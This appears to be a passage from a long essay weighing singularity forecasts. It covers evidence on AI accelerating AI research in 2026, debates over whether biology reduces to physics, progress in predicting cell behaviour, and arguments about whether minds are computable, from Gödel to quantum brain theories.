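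Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied to Altman within days in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argue that today's models cannot make themselves smarter, because the numbers that determine a model's behaviour stay fixed while people use it. This is true, but Good's argument only needs a machine that can design a better successor, and a model with fixed numbers can contribute to that. They also argue that human intelligence depends on having a living body with needs, so machines and people cannot be ranked on the same scale. They may be right about the nature of intelligence, but a company can use AI for research even if it lacks a human kind of intelligence. Their most relevant point is that people still start and direct every round of improvement.

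The best-known figure for AI's share of this work comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development on its models, compared with none in February. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) gives the company's definition of leading a task, which is completing most of it from a general instruction, with people supervising. Accounts of the figure sometimes wrongly suggest that Claude carried out a quarter of the steps alone. Claude also collaborated on about 90 per cent of the work, doing large parts of it under close direction. The two shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100 per cent.

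If AI took over a quarter of the research tasks but did them no faster than people had, the pace of progress would not change. METR tried to measure the change in pace directly, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Its staff examined internal test results, computing budgets and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

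These conclusions have wide margins of error. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Outsiders can check the doubling against published test scores, but not the claim that AI caused most of it.

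That claim matters because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of that gain. But the 2024 acceleration shows that one new training method can almost double the pace of progress without any feedback loop.

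In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if METR is right after all. If better software and more computing had each contributed half of overall progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She treats labour and experimental computing as equally important, so she squares this figure to find the increase in labour, which gives four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

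Other forecasters convert labour into progress differently. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers about five times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic had earlier suggested that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it was then seeing. The estimates differ largely because of disagreement about how much limited computing power and other bottlenecks slow research.

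METR reported no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout, so its record does not show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. Cotra remarked that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this depends on the speed-up compounding, which one year of doubled progress cannot establish.

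Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from as early as July had passed the company's early warning level.

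By the end of 2026, AI was doing a large part of AI research and had probably sped up progress at one company. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, and nobody had shown that this was happening.

### Applying the dependence test

These forecasts do not rely on the physics premise. Task lengths, coding speeds, revenue and r measure what AI systems and their developers achieve, and they would have the same values if living things contained something beyond physics. Thorstad and the economists do not mention reductionism either, and their objections would apply equally to a company staffed by very fast human beings.

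These forecasts also do not depend on most of the claims in the computation premise. A forecaster can deny that organisms can be simulated, or that thinking is computation, without changing any number in the AI Futures Model. The loop does not require a solution to every problem either, since human researchers have improved AI for decades without being able to solve undecidable problems.

These forecasts still need the performance premise, but only for AI research. They assume that machines can do the tasks that improve AI at least as well as people can and at an acceptable cost. Even if Penrose is right and no algorithm can do some of those tasks, AI could do the others. His argument would then become a case of the economists' objection, because people would always have to do part of the work, and that part would limit the pace. Progress would speed up and then stop accelerating.

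Even if machines can do all of the research, a runaway also requires high enough returns and enough computing for experiments. It fails if the returns, r, are only 0.7, or if research depends on experiments that more thinking cannot replace. A forecaster could also be right about AI research and wrong about technology in general, because better software does not shorten laboratory experiments in medicine or materials science.

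## Whether biology reduces to physics, and whether a forecast needs it to

Most modern critics of the physics premise accept that organisms consist of physical parts, but deny that physics can explain organisms. Hardly any of them believe in a life force. Gatherer (2010), in *So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology*, traces the decline of vitalism, the belief in such a force, which biologists had almost abandoned by the 1920s. Eduard Buchner had shown in 1897 that fermentation can go on without living cells, and vitalists could suggest few experiments of their own.

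### Physical parts without physical explanations

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the best-known statement of this position. The physicist Philip Anderson assumed that the same basic laws control minds, bodies and all other matter, but he denied that anyone could therefore "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". One of his examples is the shapes of molecules. An ammonia molecule turns inside out, like an umbrella in the wind, about 30 billion times a second, so it never settles into either of its two shapes. A sugar molecule is too large to do this and stays in one of two mirror-image forms. The laws that govern molecules are the same for both forms, yet living things make nearly all their sugar in the same one. A physicist can explain why the molecule keeps its form, but has to observe organisms to find out which form they use.

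Anderson's argument counts against calculating an organism from particle physics alone, but not against measuring the organism first and then simulating it, which is how researchers plan to emulate a brain.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr took a similar view. In a passage that Hu (2012) quotes in *Emergence*, Mayr accepts that organisms contain the same matter as everything else and that nothing in them conflicts with physics or chemistry. But he did not think that biologists could explain organisms from their smallest parts upwards. In a 1961 article he asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air arrived that day. A physiologist could trace how both affected the bird, down to its molecules. But warblers migrate in the first place because they eat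 insects, and those that stayed for the northern winter starved. Like the explanation that malaria keeps the sickle-cell gene common, this one depends on survival and inheritance over many generations, so nobody would find it by examining one bird.

Denis Noble, a British physiologist who built a computer model of a heart cell in 1960, argues that causes also run downwards, from the whole cell to its parts. Proteins in the cell's outer membrane let electrically charged atoms through, which changes the voltage across the membrane. The voltage then opens and closes the proteins, and this loop produces the heartbeat. When Noble held the voltage constant in the model, the rhythm stopped, because no protein produces it alone. He concludes that no level of biology, including the molecular one, is more truly causal than the others. His evidence came from a computer model, so downward causes of this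 kind do not prevent simulation, as long as the model includes the loop.

### Functions that nobody can list in advance

In *Biocosmology*, Cortês and colleagues (2022), who include the biologist Stuart Kauffman and three physicists, argue more radically that nobody could derive today's living world from the Big Bang, even with an unlimited computer. Physicists usually first define every state a system could be in, such as all the possible positions and speeds of the planets. They then use laws to work out how it moves from one state to another. Cortês and colleagues think this method fails for life because evolution keeps adding to the possible states.

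Kauffman often illustrates this with the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish level in the water. He says it evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm could evolve to live in them, which gave the bladder a further role. Kauffman argues that nobody could have included "home for a worm" in a list of possible functions before swim bladders existed.

The same paper models how possibilities multiply when existing things combine to make new ones. Ten things can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty can form more than a million. This growth can become extremely fast, but the combinations could still be listed in principle, so it does not show that the possible functions cannot be. A defender of reduction can also reply that a swim bladder was always a possible arrangement of atoms. The physicist's list would include that arrangement, though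 not a description of its function. Cortês and colleagues describe their own results as far from firmly established.

If they are right, nobody can work out what evolution will produce next. Forecasters of machine intelligence do not need to, because their forecasts concern machines and, at most, the brain, which has already evolved. Kauffman makes the same argument about technology, saying that nobody can list its future uses either. Vinge could have agreed, because he expected the singularity to make the future unpredictable.

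### Fokas's argument from trial and error

Fokas (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?*, argues from biology against the singularity, naming both Vinge and Kurzweil. He thinks people who expect machines to surpass the brain have generalised from their knowledge of physics. Physicists can make predictions because physics has fundamental laws that do not change. Mathematics is so powerful in physics because physicists can use it to state those laws and work out their consequences.

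According to Fokas, evolution works by trial and error and builds on what already exists, adding new mechanisms without necessarily discarding old ones. An organism therefore often has several completely different ways of doing the same job, some more efficient than others. His example is learning, for which neurons change their connections by many unrelated mechanisms. The resulting systems overlap and have an "illogical" complexity that no designer would have chosen.

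Fokas infers that basic biological processes presumably follow no global laws. Since mathematics is most powerful when such laws exist, he suggests that mathematics, and algorithms in general, may be unable to do for biology what they did for physics. He compares believers in reduction and computation to Plato, who ranked the orbits of the stars, which reason could work out, above the stars themselves. He instead recommends a more flexible approach that uses ideas from how neurons work, such as association and generalisation.

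Many philosophers of biology would accept that biology has few laws of its own, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Gatherer describes J. J. C. Smart's argument from the 1960s that biology is physics applied to particular objects, much as engineering is. An engineer can use general physics to calculate whether a bridge will stand, without any laws specific to bridges.

The step from laws to algorithms is the weakest part of Fokas's argument. English spelling is the result of centuries of accident, and no general law generates it, yet a computer can check it very well. A program that learns from examples can pick up irregular patterns as well as regular ones. Fokas himself includes protein folding and antibiotic development among AI's successes. He also says that mechanical systems cannot adapt as living cells do, which is true of a clock but harder to defend for a neural network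 during training.

Denton, the biologist who regarded organisms as wholes, concluded that an engineer would have to specify an entire organism at once and could not assemble it from independent modules. Kurzweil replied in 2005 that engineers already work this way when they use genetic algorithms, which are programs that design by trial and error. They start with many random designs, keep the best, combine and alter them, and repeat. They make small changes throughout a design instead of perfecting one part at a time, and the results can look as disorderly as the organic molecules Denton described. Kurzweil added that organisms and machines differ in modularity only by degree, since organs have identifiable jobs and some machines are not modular.

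His examples were tiny compared with the human genome, which has billions of bits, while the most complex genetic algorithms of the time used codes of tens of thousands. Today's large neural networks support his point better, because training adjusts billions of numbers together and nobody designs the parts separately. Denton may still be right that organisms are much more tightly integrated than any machine, but that would not make a machine incapable of intelligent work.

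### One function in many materials

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel set out what it would take to reduce one science to another. According to Gatherer's summary, scientists must be able to translate every term of the higher science into terms of the lower one and derive all the higher science's laws from the lower one's. In the standard example, heat, a physicist can translate the temperature of a gas into the average energy of its moving molecules, and then derive laws about gases from laws about molecules.

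Attempts to do the same for genetics around 1970 had mixed results. Every gene consists of DNA, but no term in molecular biology captures everything that classical geneticists meant by "gene". The philosopher Philip Kitcher also argued that describing the DNA adds detail to the explanation of why parents' genes sort independently into eggs and sperm, but does not improve it. The explanation is a set of rules for separating and shuffling pairs of objects, and those rules would apply equally well whatever the objects were made of.

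Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor turned this sort of example into a general argument against reduction, now called the argument from multiple realizability. Putnam observed in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is very different from a person's. Anyone who identifies pain with one physical state must therefore find a state that every creature in pain shares. Fodor extended the point to other sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but the coins, paper and shells that people have used as money have nothing interesting in common physically, so no translation of "money" into physics would help an economist.

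This argument against reduction supports the possibility of machine intelligence. If remembering or planning can occur in quite different materials, a machine might be able to do it too, and Putnam himself compared mental states to the states of a computing machine. Fokas's observation about learning also supports this possibility, because if brains learn by several unrelated mechanisms, learning does not depend on any one of them.

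A simulation doesn't have to meet Nagel's conditions either. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg holds that two systems in exactly the same physical state must also be in the same biological state, even if nobody can translate between the physical and biological descriptions. If he is right, a modeller who reproduces enough of the physical detail will reproduce the biology, whether or not anybody has reduced it to physics.

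But multiple realizability does not show that a mind can be made of any material. An octopus and a person both think with neurons, which contain many similar proteins, so Putnam's example covers a narrower range of materials than it seems to. He later abandoned his comparison of minds to computing machines.

Some critics reply that living things, unlike computers, do not separate function from material. A phone can switch from a map to a game by changing the program it runs on the same chips. A living cell constantly breaks down and rebuilds its working parts, and this activity is much of what it means for the cell to be alive. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that minds may depend on features of this chemistry that computers lack. If so, a silicon device that sent the same signals as a neuron might have only some of the features that matter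 for a mind.

Whether a forecast needs biology to reduce to physics depends on the function it expects machines to perform. An artificial heart can pump blood without growing or repairing itself, but a heart made that way could not grow with a child. Consciousness may be like growth, and if so, someone hoping to survive as a brain emulation would have good reason to worry. Research seems more like pumping, since AI systems, which have no metabolism, were doing a large share of the work at one leading company by 2026. Some critics argue that no computer could even simulate an organism, but if they are right, these systems can still do the work they already do.

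### How well computers predict cells

Gatherer uses a calculation to argue against people who expect a singularity to make everything knowable. At least 193 genes affect how *Bacillus* bacteria form spores. If each gene is either on or off, there are 2¹⁹³, or about 10⁵⁸, combinations. A computer performing 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which Gatherer takes as the practical limit for a laptop-sized machine, would need almost three times the age of the universe to go through them.

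The arithmetic is right, but a modeller would not need to try every combination. To keep the example simple, Gatherer assumes that all the genes matter equally and do not interact. The outcome then depends only on how many genes are on, which leaves 194 possibilities. Real genes do interact, but a real cell passes through only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and a simulation can follow the path it takes.

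Researchers have done this for a very simple cell. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, and nobody knew exactly what 149 of them did. Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues at the University of Illinois then modelled a slightly larger version with 493 genes. By 2025 they had simulated its entire cycle of about 100 minutes, including growth, DNA copying and division. The simulated cells took about as long to divide as real ones. The team used measured reaction rates and images of real cells, and constrained the cell's changing shape with further measurements, rather than deriving the results from the laws of physics. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and the body has tens of trillions of cells.

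Proteins have been easier to predict. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to work out how a protein folds by calculating the forces between its atoms. AlphaFold instead learned from about 170,000 known structures, and in its 2020 test it typically placed a protein's backbone to within about a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. Learning from data also works for some questions about DNA. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* describes a model that reads a million letters of DNA and predicts how a change in them will affect gene activity in a particular type of cell. At 90 per cent precision, it finds twice as many of the changes that matter as earlier methods did.

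Predicting how a whole cell will respond to changes in its genes is much harder. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of which had been pretrained on large collections of cell data. In one test, the models were trained on the results of raising the activity of 100 genes individually and 62 genes pairs, then had to predict the effects of raising 62 other pairs. Adding the separate effects of the two genes in each pair gave clearly better predictions than any of the models.

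Adding two genes' separate effects cannot predict when the pair will do something unexpected. The researchers found 5,035 such effects among 124,000 possibilities, and none of the models identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change. In another test, on single genes whose alteration was not in the training data, no deep model consistently predicted better than the average response. A simple linear model did, after training on similar experiments in another type of cell. All the data came from four sets of experiments on cancer cells, so the result might not hold for healthy tissue.

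Later comparisons have produced mixed results. *Systema* reports that simple averages do about as well as established models on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four. But *VCBench* (2026) points out that a simple method can get the overall pattern right and still be badly wrong about which genes a change affects. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* treats the question as open because deep models do better on some measures.

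In December 2026 a deep model clearly did better than simply predicting the average response. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, describe a Google DeepMind system trained on 564 million cell profiles. In 32 tests it recovered 49 per cent of the signal recoverable from such noisy data, while predicting the average response recovered 33 per cent. The team also used it to search for compounds that make thyroid cancer cells easier for immune cells to attack. Some of the compounds it suggested worked in the laboratory, though their effectiveness varied between cell lines.

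In the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, another measure of progress, teams had to predict what would happen when researchers turned down each of 300 genes in unfamiliar types of human cell. According to Wang, Yuan and colleagues' *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), predicting the same average response for every gene scores 0, and a repeat of the real experiment scores 1. The median in the preliminary round was 0.071. In the final, the winning team from the gene-sequencing company Illumina scored 0.44 and the runners-up 0.33, according to the Chinese outlet 网易's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

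The leading teams started with results from experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted them to fit the new cells. Such data already existed for 298 of the 300 genes. Illumina (2026) credited its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of these measurements. The runners-up, two independent researchers, combined public data from 128 studies.

### Prediction without reduction

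None of these teams derived a cell's behaviour from physics. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from centuries of records without knowing why they happened, and AlphaFold's success is partly of that kind. Conversely, a physicist can fully explain why a tossed coin lands as it does, yet be unable to predict the next toss. The accuracy of a prediction therefore does not show whether biology reduces to physics.

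Even if Fokas is right that biology has no global laws, he could be wrong about how much algorithms can do there. The low scores for altered genes support him somewhat, but they may only mean that researchers have measured too few cells. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that a group of public and private organisations had committed $1.8 billion in October 2026 to collecting more data and to the computing and tools this requires.

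*Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) suggests a way to test whether including known mechanisms improves a cell model's predictions. Researchers would build two models, identical except that one must obey established biochemical rules, and compare their predictions for new drugs or genetic changes. If the rules made no difference, biochemistry might still correctly explain what the cell does, but it would not be the best way to predict it.

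### Longer lives and simulated drug trials

Kurzweil's medical forecasts depend much more on biology than his forecasts of machine intelligence do. In his 2024 book, he expects people who look after their health to reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, the point after which each year of medical progress would add at least a year to their life expectancy. He also expects computer simulations to replace much of the drug testing on human volunteers and to finish in hours what now takes years.

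Past progress has been much slower. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel calculated in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy at birth had risen by about three months a year since 1840. Escape velocity requires a gain of at least twelve months a year for people who are already old.

If living things depended on something nonphysical, a simulation of the body's molecules would leave it out, and the forecast of simulated trials would lose its support. Medicine would still work, because a treatment can help patients before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. If organisms are physical but nobody can explain them in terms of physics, a simulation might still learn to predict from records of real patients. The forecast could then still hold, but its date would depend on how quickly researchers could collect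 the records.

Even if biology reduces to physics, a simulated trial has to be extremely accurate to replace a human one. More than 90 per cent of drugs that enter human trials fail, according to the CellGemma team. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidates work, and a simulation correctly classifies 80 per cent of the good drugs and 80 per cent of the bad ones. It will approve 8 good drugs and 18 bad ones, so 31 per cent of the approved drugs will work. Testing only those drugs in humans would triple the success rate of human trials and save a great deal of money, but no regulator could accept the simulation in place of the trials. For 95 per cent of the approved drugs to work, the simulation would have to reject about 99.5 per cent of the bad ones.

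Some facts about biology that make little difference to machine intelligence are serious obstacles to simulating patients. A machine can plan or remember by any method that works, but a simulated patient has to respond as real patients do. If, as Fokas says, a body has several ways of doing the same job, a drug that blocks one may fail because another takes over. If Kauffman is right that nobody can list everything a part of an organism might do, a simulation may leave out the function that causes a side effect.

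Treatments for ageing are also hard to test, because nobody has decades of data on people who took a new drug. Researchers can measure substitutes, such as chemical changes in the blood, but they still have to find out whether improving these makes people live longer. Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea of escape velocity, proposes to repair the damage that builds up with age without first working out all the processes that cause it. This would require less understanding of the body, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the repairs lasted.

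AI can speed up the part of this work that happens on computers. In the Virtual Cell Challenge, Wang, Yuan and colleagues used an AI research system that ran 4,550 computer experiments in 34 days and raised its score from 0.10 to 0.23, with people guiding it. It could obtain only two official results a day, so it built its own approximate test, and several of its largest gains came after it made that test more accurate. Drug trials have no equally quick substitute, and faster computers don't shorten the wait to see how patients age.

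If Kurzweil's medical forecasts fail, machines could still design better machines, so Good's intelligence explosion is unaffected. Kurzweil's own singularity is more vulnerable to such a failure, because the devices he expects to connect brains to the cloud would have to work safely inside the body for many years. Biological problems could delay these devices long after machines had overtaken human researchers.

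## Whether living minds can be computed

A brain could be entirely physical and still do something that no computer can simulate. The theory of computation describes what can be worked out by following fixed rules, and nothing guarantees that all physical processes fall within those limits. Chalmers's case for brain emulation therefore relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis to rule this out.

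### What known physics supports

The original Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can by following fixed rules. It was about human calculation, not physics. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote, and the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wanted to define exactly what such a person could calculate. Brains might do other things as well, so the thesis does not support the view that minds work by computing. Piccinini (2007) makes this argument in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*.

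Copeland and Shagrir set out several versions of the physical thesis, some stronger than others, in *Physical Computability Theses*. The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing device can. The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Brain emulation requires the bold thesis to be true of brains, whether or not brains are computers.

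The bold thesis also matters to the study of artificial life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, describes Steen Rasmussen's argument that a computer could contain life, because life is a physical process and computers can simulate any physical process. Rennard objects that nobody has proved that computers can do this.

Good evidence supports the modest thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, every computing machine that engineers have built computes only what a Turing machine can. This includes quantum computers, which can solve some problems much faster but cannot solve any that a Turing machine cannot.

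Physicists and philosophers have designed hypothetical machines that would compute more than a Turing machine can. In one design, a computer runs forever while an observer travels near a huge rotating black hole. Space and time there might be so distorted that, after an hour by the observer's clock, the endless calculation would lie entirely in the observer's past. The observer could then learn whether a program ever stops, which no Turing machine can determine for every program. But the computer might need unlimited memory, and a machine that runs forever is certain to break down eventually.

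The bold thesis is less secure. Most known physical laws produce results that a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy. In 1981, however, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that, under the equation that describes waves, a wave can start in a state that a computer can calculate and develop into one that it cannot. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such a complicated starting state is unlikely to arise in nature, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

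Randomness is another difficulty for the bold thesis, which may be false in its strictest form if radioactive decay is truly random. There are only as many computer programs as there are whole numbers, but there are far more infinite sequences of zeros and ones, so a truly random process that ran forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could generate. This difficulty would hardly matter to Sandberg and Bostrom, who already allow for noise in the brain, because a computer could take random numbers from a physical source.

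Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether either thesis is true. A critic can therefore reasonably doubt that brains are computable, but to argue that they are not, the critic has to identify something in brains that computers cannot reproduce.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that mathematical insight could not be computed. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

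A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "This system cannot prove this sentence". A consistent system cannot prove it, so the sentence is true. Lucas's argument runs as follows:

1. If a mathematician's mind is a machine, some formal system yields exactly the theorems that she can prove.
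2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. She can see that this sentence is true.
4. Therefore, her mind is not that machine, and the same reasoning excludes every other machine.

Programmers cannot escape by adding the sentence to the system as a new axiom, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence.

The best reply is that the mathematician may not be able to see that the sentence is true. She can see that it is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, she also has to know that the system is consistent, and in this case the system is her own reasoning. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she cannot prove hers.

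According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas answered that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also suggested that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. But that assumption could be necessary and still be false. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the system behind a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence.

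Gödel himself thought his theorems showed only that either the human mind can do more mathematics than any machine or there are mathematical truths that no human mind could ever prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows that this either-or statement follows rigorously from natural assumptions about proof and truth, but the same assumptions cannot establish that the mind surpasses every machine. This debate concerns an idealised mathematician, without the limitations and defects of real ones.

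In 1994 Penrose offered a new argument that does not require the mathematician to examine the system and find it consistent. Suppose she learns that her reasoning is equivalent to a system F. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound, and that it remains sound when she adds the true statement "I am F". She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But she is now equivalent to the enlarged system, which cannot prove that sentence. Penrose concludes that she was never equivalent to F.

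Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers this argument much better than the earlier one, but attributes the contradiction to the reasoner's certainty that her reasoning is sound. Let G be the sentence "She does not believe G", and suppose she is certain that she never believes a contradiction. If she believed G, she would know that she believed it, so she would also believe that G was false. Since she is certain that she never believes a contradiction, she concludes that she does not believe G. But that is what G states, so she now believes G and has contradicted herself.

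This reasoning does not assume that she is a computer. Any kind of mind that was certain of its own consistency would have the same problem, so the problem does not show that minds are not computers.

Even if Lucas were right, he would have shown only that people can recognise the truth of certain unusual sentences that a given machine cannot prove. AI systems can do a great deal of mathematics without this ability. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since progressed to mathematical research.

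### Quantum effects in the brain

If human thought is not computable, something physical in the brain presumably makes it so. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed looking in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. They suggested that microtubules hold quantum superpositions, in which a particle or molecule is in a combination of several states. In their theory, gravity makes these superpositions collapse in a way that no algorithm can reproduce, and the collapse produces moments of consciousness.

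*A Note on the Lucas Argument* points out that this proposal is separate from the argument about Gödel's theorem, and either could fail without the other. The proposal also requires new physics, because ordinary quantum mechanics would not make the brain uncomputable. It would make a brain harder to simulate on a conventional computer, perhaps enough to delay emulation until large quantum computers were available.

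The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2000 that the brain is too warm and wet for the proposal to work. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark calculated that decoherence would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is at least ten billion times as long.

Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. After correcting for the differences, they calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still at least ten times too short to match the firing of a neuron, but they argued that energy from the cell and ordered water around the microtubules might make the superpositions last longer. Nobody has shown that this happens in a living brain or that it affects thought.

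In *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, Jedlicka (2017) defends a more modest role for quantum effects. Experiments had suggested that some living things use them, for example in photosynthesis and in the magnetic sense of birds. The evidence from photosynthesis has since weakened, because a 2020 review by Jianshu Cao and colleagues concluded that the effects are too short-lived to help. Jedlicka also argues that the brain may amplify tiny quantum fluctuations, because a small disturbance in one neuron can sometimes set off an avalanche of activity in many others. He acknowledges that there is not yet direct evidence of important quantum effects in neurons.

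Even if he is right, this would support only Aaronson's doubt about copying a particular person exactly, not a doubt about machine intelligence.

### Rosen's causal loops

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen looked for the obstacle in the organisation of living things. A cell relies on enzymes, proteins that speed up its chemical reactions. Enzymes wear out, so the cell needs machinery to replace them, and that machinery wears out too. In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen argued that organisms avoid an endless series of repairers because their parts make one another. A cell takes in food and energy from outside, but it makes everything that does the making. His argument can be put in four steps:

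1. In an organism, the causes that produce and maintain each working part form a closed loop inside the organism.
2. A machine cannot contain such a loop, because something outside it always has to make or maintain some of its parts.
3. Computers can fully simulate only systems that are organised like machines.
4. Therefore, no computer can fully simulate an organism.

The best reply came in 2009 from Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart, who wrote down a loop of Rosen's kind in the lambda calculus. This is a formal language that Church invented, and it can express exactly what a Turing machine can compute. Its functions can take other functions as inputs, and can even take themselves. For any operation F, a standard construction gives an expression X for which

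X = F(X)

so X is the result of applying F to X itself. Circular definitions of this sort are routine in programming. Mossio and his colleagues concluded that there is no obstacle in principle to simulating Rosen's loop on a computer.

They added that the loop may not capture everything that matters about life, and that a richer definition might still be a problem for computers. Defenders of Rosen can also point out that the computer running the simulation does not maintain itself, since technicians have to replace its chips. This may mean that a simulated organism is not alive, but the simulation can still be accurate, just as a computer can simulate a fire without burning.

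Rosen also held that organisms are anticipatory, meaning that they act on expectations about the future. *Rethinking the Experiment* (Nadin, 2016) treats this as a basic difference between living things and machines, which it says only react. But a chess program chooses each move by examining possible future positions, so machines can anticipate if anticipation means acting on a model of the future.

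### Uses that nobody can list

Kauffman's claim that nobody could have listed the possible functions of a swim bladder in advance is similar to an argument he makes about AI. In 2022 he, Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can have general intelligence. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent. One of Kauffman's examples is an engine block, which can be used as a tractor frame, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts.

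1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance.
3. An algorithm can handle only possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. Therefore, no algorithm can have general intelligence.

The argument is weakest in its claim about what algorithms can handle, because a program can produce things that nobody has listed if it can combine familiar parts in new ways. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, and no programmer could list them, but a language model can produce a sensible one that nobody has written before. Fixing the vocabulary beforehand does not prevent this, just as a fixed alphabet has not prevented people from describing new inventions.

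In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave 256 people and three AI chatbots a standard psychological test, which asked for unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average for creativity, although the best human answers matched or beat theirs. This is limited evidence against Roli and his colleagues' argument, because the chatbots' training data probably included many lists of unusual uses, and suggesting a use for a rope in a test is easier than noticing one during a climb.

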